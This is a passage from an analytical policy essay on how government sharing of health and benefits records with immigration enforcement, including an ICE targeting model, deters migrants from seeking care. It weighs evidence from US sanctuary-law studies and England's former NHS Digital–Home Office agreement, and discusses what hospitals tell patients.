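Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many tools for policing, migration and benefits. The public bodies must say which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, and what they will do if that harm occurs. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027.

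Article 27 doesn't require a public body to forecast take-up, compare the system with one that uses fewer records, or count who stays away after launch, though a careful official could include frightened patients in the assessment. The body must update the assessment if it considers that the facts have changed, but it won't notice that people are staying away if it doesn't count them.

The US rules are closer in some ways. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write an impact assessment for each "high-impact" AI system, covering its expected benefit, data, costs and potential effects. Agencies must also watch for harm after launch and seek public feedback. Lost take-up would fit under several of those headings, though the guidance doesn't name it. The guidance also wouldn't require DHS to check whether ELITE reduces take-up, because DHS decided that ELITE isn't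 high-impact.

DHS published its public charge estimates because presidential orders require a cost-benefit analysis for major regulations. Buying software or loading new addresses into it isn't normally a regulation. So DHS had to estimate how many people would leave Medicaid because of a change in green card policy, but it didn't have to make a similar estimate before ICE gave its officers access to Medicaid addresses.

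### Starting in stages

An authority that wants to measure its model's effect should start collecting figures at least two years before anybody announces the model, because people react to leaks and proposals. If it starts on launch day, many of those who leave will already have gone. Monthly counts of new registrations, missed follow-ups and first visits by people who are already very ill would be more useful than total enrolment.

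The authority could then divide 60 districts at random into three groups of 20. In the first group, clinics share nothing. In the second, clinics share records but officers look people up by hand. In the third, the model searches the shared records. Officers follow the same arrest policy everywhere and stay away from the clinics. If registrations fall by 2% in the districts without sharing, 9% in those with sharing alone and 10.5% in those with the model, sharing accounts for about 7 points of the drop and the model for another 1.5. Some people in the comparison districts will hear about the sharing and the model and be frightened too, so both figures are probably too low.

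The gain is easier to measure. In the districts with the model, staff can run it twice on the same day, once with clinic records and once without, and log the people it flags only when those records are included. They should also log whether each of those flags turned out to be correct.

The authority should decide in advance what losses would make it pause the system. If it values an extra detection at $15,000, then 120 extra detections justify losses of up to $1.8 million. In the clinic example, extra false flags account for $513,000 of that. The remaining $1.287 million is equivalent to about 640 patients losing a year's care, or a 6.4% fall in attendance. The authority should therefore pause the system if attendance falls by more than 6.4%. In the example, it fell by 11.5%.

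The authority may rightly object that announcing such a trial would warn the targets. But a secret trial would measure how patients behave when they don't know about the system, and they would probably find out eventually. Patients may also reasonably object to an experiment that could scare them away from care for years. The authority should therefore first run a survey like the one Sugarman and colleagues used for HIV tests, telling a random half of patients about the planned use of their records and asking everyone whether they would still come. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but if a fifth of the informed half say they would stay away, the authority has learned this without loading any records.

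## Whether legal limits on data sharing bring people back

A government can try to avoid these losses by restricting what an authority may do with service records. Under the rule *b* > *p* × *L*, a restriction makes people safer if it lowers the true value of *p*, but they will come back only if they hear about the restriction and believe it.

### What each limit changes

The broadest limit is a ban on passing service data to enforcement bodies, often called a firewall. *Universal health coverage for undocumented migrants in the WHO European region* describes guidelines from the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission that call for firewalls between social services and immigration authorities. If a firewall works, a clinic's files add nothing to *p*, though an officer can still wait outside the clinic.

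A court can limit whose records an authority gets and which details they include, as the December 2025 Medicaid order did. Withholding diagnoses from ICE protects privacy but does little for someone afraid of being found, because officers need only the address. Withholding citizens' records does more for families in which only the children have Medicaid, because a citizen child's record shows where the parents live.

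An authority can also leave service records out of its model but let officers search them by hand. This protects people no officer is looking up by name. But patients can't see which files a model uses, so they may be safer without knowing it.

Deleting a family's address helps them only if they still live there, so deleting addresses after five years does almost nothing for a family that moves every three years.

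Anonymous services, such as anonymous HIV tests, require less trust because the record doesn't lead to the person. Doctors of the World UK's *Submission to PHE Call for Evidence on Data-sharing MoU* (2018), from a charity that runs clinics for people outside the National Health Service (NHS), describes a similar arrangement at a general practice (GP) in Bury. Asylum seekers could register there with any local address where they could collect post, and one used his mosque. Most still gave their real address, perhaps because they normally have to tell the Home Office where they live.

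Patients who find their own ways to stay anonymous can put themselves in danger. Papageorgiou, Wharton-Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Patient data-sharing for immigration enforcement*, report a doctor's second-hand account of a woman who gave birth under her sister's name. Staff found out when she needed a blood transfusion and her blood group didn't match the records. The Bury arrangement avoids this risk because the medical record still belongs to the right person.

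### Sanctuary laws and benefits

Much of the US research on legal limits is about sanctuary laws, which restrict local police and jails but don't stop benefits agencies from sharing their files. Studies of these laws therefore mostly test the effect of enforcement, not of record sharing.

Alsan and Yang found that sanctuary policies offset the fall in food stamp use in cities. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* looked for an effect of state laws between 2011 and 2023 by comparing changes in 568 counties, in 12 states that passed such laws, with changes in counties in states that didn't. The table shows the estimated effect on enrolment among low-income residents, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets (roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data).

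| | Counties with many ICE detainers in 2011 | Counties with few |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | +29% (−15% to +94%) | +3% (−25% to +41%) |
| Food stamps | +10% (−82% to +558%) | +28% (−42% to +181%) |

None of these results is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the laws had no effect. For food stamps in the counties with many detainers, the data are consistent with anything from an 80% fall to a rise to more than six times the original level, and any plausible effect lies well inside that range. The intervals are so wide partly because all the counties in a state got the law at the same time, so the study has closer to 12 independent cases than 568.

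The expected change was also small relative to the total enrolment the study measured. Suppose a law brought back every household that Alsan and Yang estimated had given up food stamps, raising use in that group by about 11%. If the group made up a tenth of the county's food stamp households, total enrolment would rise by only about 1%. The enrolment figures are also five-year averages, so in a new law's first year, four-fifths of the data predate it.

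The 29% rise in Medicaid enrolment is no more reliable as evidence that the laws worked. The analysis had only one year of data from before the laws, too little to check whether enrolment in the two groups of counties had followed the same trend. It also didn't adjust for whether a state had opened Medicaid to more adults, as many did from 2014.

### Limits and visits to the doctor

A study in San Francisco also found no significant change, but its estimate was much more precise. The city's health programme, Healthy San Francisco, serves adults who can't get other public insurance, mostly because of their immigration status. *Association Between Health Care Utilization and Immigration Enforcement Events in San Francisco* (Yasenov, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2020) compared visits by patients likely to be undocumented with visits by other patients in the five weeks before and after six events,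 including local ICE raids and the 2016 presidential election.

Primary care visits by the first group fell by about 1% relative to the second, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 5% rise, so a sudden 10% drop would probably have shown up. Yasenov and colleagues suggest that the city's inclusive health system protected patients from the effects of enforcement. That is plausible, but they didn't study a city without such a system. Their data also covered only existing patients, which left out people who had been too frightened to sign up.

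*Sanctuary policies and type 2 diabetes medication prescription trends* (Goglichidze, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 25,189 people with diabetes at community health centres and found no significant link between a county's sanctuary policies and whether patients got a prescription each year. But the analysis adjusted for how often each patient visited a clinic, which would hide much of the benefit if sanctuary policies help by making people less afraid to visit.

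In 1994, California voters passed Proposition 187, which would have denied most public services to undocumented people and required staff to report them. *The adverse health effects of punitive immigrant policies in the United States*, a review, describes an eye clinic where new walk-in visits fell after the vote and recovered only after a court put the measure on hold. The court acted before the measure had exposed many patients, so their fears may have been easier to reverse than fears based on actual arrests. Another study in the review found no significant fall in primary care visits, although 65% of clinic directors thought visits had fallen or knew of someone who had delayed care.

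### England's agreement on patient data

England ended an agreement to share patient data with the Home Office, so it should be a good place to see whether people return to healthcare. The NHS had been giving the Home Office patients' details since 2013, without the patients' consent and sometimes without their doctors' knowledge. An agreement that took effect in January 2017 formalised this. NHS Digital, which held the data, could give the Home Office a patient's last known address, date of birth, GP's details and date of registration. The Home Office asked about particular people, so the records were shared without feeding an enforcement model.

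Some patients stayed away because of data sharing. Doctors of the World UK describes a woman it calls Raquel, who came to its London clinic in February 2018 for help registering with a GP. She needed a steady supply of steroids, which are dangerous to stop suddenly. When staff told her that the Home Office could get her details, she decided not to register. She cut her dose to make the tablets last and ended up back in hospital as an emergency. A man who had lived in Britain for 19 years was taking a friend's blood pressure medicine. After staff told him about the data-sharing agreement, he decided not to see a GP until his twentieth year in the country, when he planned to apply for legal status.

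The charity's numbers don't show a jump in fear after the agreement became public. *The negative health effects of hostile environment policies on migrants* (Weller, Crosby and colleagues, 2019) reports that 114 of the charity's 1,474 adult patients in 2016 had not tried to use the NHS because they feared arrest. In 2017, 96 people gave fear of arrest or of being reported to the Home Office as a reason. The two counts aren't fully comparable because the total number of patients may have changed, but many people were evidently afraid before they could have read about the agreement. Staff did notice patients becoming much less willing to give their addresses, even to the charity.

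Doctors of the World UK's *NHS Digital and DHSC refuse to suspend migrant data-sharing agreement* (2018) reports that NHS Digital dismissed the evidence of deterrence as "anecdotal". Public Health England's *PHE call for evidence* (2018) accepted that fear of deportation kept people from seeking care but noted much less evidence about data sharing itself. The charity's cases help fill that gap, because Raquel and others changed their minds immediately after learning about the sharing, but the cases can't show how many people in England did the same.

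### After the agreement ended

In May 2018, the government said it would limit Home Office requests for patient data to cases involving serious crime, and on 9 November it withdrew its data-sharing agreement with NHS Digital. Local Government Lawyer's *NHS Digital ends agreement to share migrant patient data with Home Office* reports that the withdrawal followed a legal challenge by the Migrants' Rights Network. *Amending, suspending, unending* (Johnson, 2018) reports that the government announced plans for a new agreement the same day. Hospitals continued to report some patients with unpaid bills to the Home Office.

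Two years later, many migrants were still afraid to seek healthcare. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, surveyed 310 migrants in December 2020 and January 2021. Healthcare Leader reported that 43% would be scared to seek healthcare during the pandemic. Novara Media's *Migrants Are Scared to Get the Coronavirus Vaccine* reported that data sharing was the main fear. Eight in ten people without legal status were afraid, but so were 17% of those with permanent permission to stay.

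There was no matching survey from 2017, so fear may have fallen considerably after the agreement ended, even if it was still common. Some of that fear was also justified, given the rules on unpaid bills. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of GP registrations before and after the withdrawal, which would be a much better test. The health department had commissioned a review of the agreement's effects. In *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Doyle-Price (2019) promised to publish the review once it was complete. It is unclear whether it was published.

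The vaccination campaign tested reassurance more directly. In February 2021, the government said undocumented people could get a Covid vaccine without immigration checks. *Strategies and action points to ensure equitable uptake of COVID-19 vaccinations* drew on interviews with 32 migrants that ended the next month. It still found fears about data sharing and suggested that the government needed to communicate the offer better. Many of the migrants also worried about side effects or the vaccine's contents, which privacy assurances would not address.

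*The Challenge of Reaching Undocumented Migrants with COVID-19 Vaccination* (Matlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a more encouraging case, in which thousands of people came to a pop-up clinic in London in May 2021 after assurances that nobody would pass on their details. There is no similar clinic without those assurances to compare it with, so it's impossible to tell how many people came because of them rather than because the clinic was convenient.

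### Why a broken promise costs more than one

The hypothetical mother in the first section applies for food stamps if she thinks doing so raises her chance of detention by less than 5 percentage points. Suppose she puts the increase at 10 points if the agency shares its records and 1 point if it doesn't. If *q* is how likely she thinks the agency is to keep a promise not to share, her estimate in percentage points is

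*p* = 10 − 9*q*.

She applies only if *q* is above about 56%. If she is 80% confident in the promise, she puts the risk at 2.8 points and applies. If the government breaks the promise and later makes it again, her confidence might be only 40%. She would then put the risk at 6.4 points and stay away, even if the new promise were identical. ICE's 2013 memo lasted 12 years, so a family that trusted it has good reason to ask how long the next one will last.

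She also needs the promise to last as long as her address is useful. If a government has a 10% chance of dropping the rule each year, the chance that it lasts five years is 59%, barely enough for her. If the agency deletes her address after one year, the promise only has to last that year, which has a 90% chance. So a reliable deletion date could make up for a good deal of distrust.

Deletion is much less reliable once another agency has a copy, as ICE's trouble accounting for the January 2026 Medicaid file showed. The states suing the government argued, reasonably, that an agency that couldn't identify the Medicaid records it had should not get more, NPR reported. In England, the Home Office sent just over 3,000 requests for addresses in 2017, according to Johnson. That was enough to frighten patients, but a few thousand answers are easier to track than a file on millions of people.

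### The case against limits

The British government argued that people using a taxpayer-funded service could not reasonably expect it to keep their addresses from other departments trying to trace them. It said the Home Office asked NHS Digital only after other attempts to find someone had failed, and that some of the people it sought had committed violent or sexual offences. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that NHS Digital approved 1,297 requests between November 2017 and January 2018 and could trace the person in 81% of cases. At that rate, a complete ban on sharing addresses would have deprived the Home Office of about 350 leads a month.

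A narrower rule could have avoided the part of that drawback that matters most to public safety. The May 2018 change still allowed sharing for serious crime, and Johnson writes that it stopped 90% of the sharing. If so, most of the requests had little to do with dangerous offenders.

However, a rule with exceptions is harder to explain. Papageorgiou and colleagues interviewed 12 people in July 2018, nearly all of them clinicians who worked with migrants, and only four could fully describe the agreement. If doctors can't explain an exception, their patients are unlikely to understand it.

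Limits on data sharing might bring back fewer patients than their supporters expect. If officers can't get addresses from health records, they may make more arrests in streets and workplaces, and arrests in public view frighten people too.

### What should hospitals tell patients?

US hospitals have had to decide what to tell immigrant patients about data sharing while the rules keep changing. Emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for emergency and pregnancy care given to immigrants who can't get ordinary Medicaid, and hospital staff often help patients apply from their beds. For *With ICE Using Medicaid Data, Hospitals and States Are in a Bind*, KFF Health News contacted more than a dozen hospitals and hospital associations in early 2026. None of those that replied said they directly warned applicants that ICE might get their information.

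The argument against warning patients about data sharing is that someone could avoid care and die as a result. Leonardo Cuello, a researcher at Georgetown University, told KFF Health News that many immigrants would foreseeably stop getting emergency treatment. Half of Emergency Medicaid cases are births of US citizens, and a mother who avoids the hospital puts both herself and her baby at risk.

Sarah Grusin, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, argued that hospitals should tell patients about the data sharing, because nobody can protect the information once a patient has submitted it. A patient who finds out afterwards can no longer choose whether to submit it, and may stop believing the hospital about other things. Some official assurances were out of date. California still told people on its application form in February 2026 that their immigration information was confidential,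 and Utah took down a similar statement only after the newsroom asked about it.

Grusin's argument is stronger on the application, and Cuello's is stronger on the treatment. Federal law requires hospitals to stabilise emergency patients whether or not they apply for Medicaid, and the application, not the treatment, puts their address in the Medicaid file. Staff could therefore treat a patient first, then explain the risk before she signs anything. She could refuse to apply, but she might then owe thousands of dollars and the hospital might never be paid. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason, as well as a medical one, not to tell patients about the risk.

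This would not remove the danger Cuello describes. A woman who hears from a neighbour that "the hospital gives your address to ICE" may not learn that she can give birth there without applying. Hospitals would need to publicise the right to emergency care at least as widely as the warning.

The warning should also explain who is at risk. Doctors of the World UK told patients that the 2017 agreement didn't affect people who had never had contact with the Home Office, unless they left a large hospital bill unpaid. A US hospital would have to explain that the rules depend on the patient's state and immigration status. The judge who wrote the Medicaid order has said he is unsure how it should apply to people protected under DACA, according to Law360. Grusin advises people who have enrolled before, or whose address is easy to find online, to assume that immigration officials already have their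 address.

In England, a warning has also weakened patients' legal position. Hospitals had told overseas visitors that the Home Office might learn of their unpaid bills, and the Court of Appeal held that these patients therefore could not reasonably expect the information to stay private. *Private by default* argues that the ruling was wrong. If other courts followed it, an honest warning from a hospital could make it harder for patients to challenge the sharing later.
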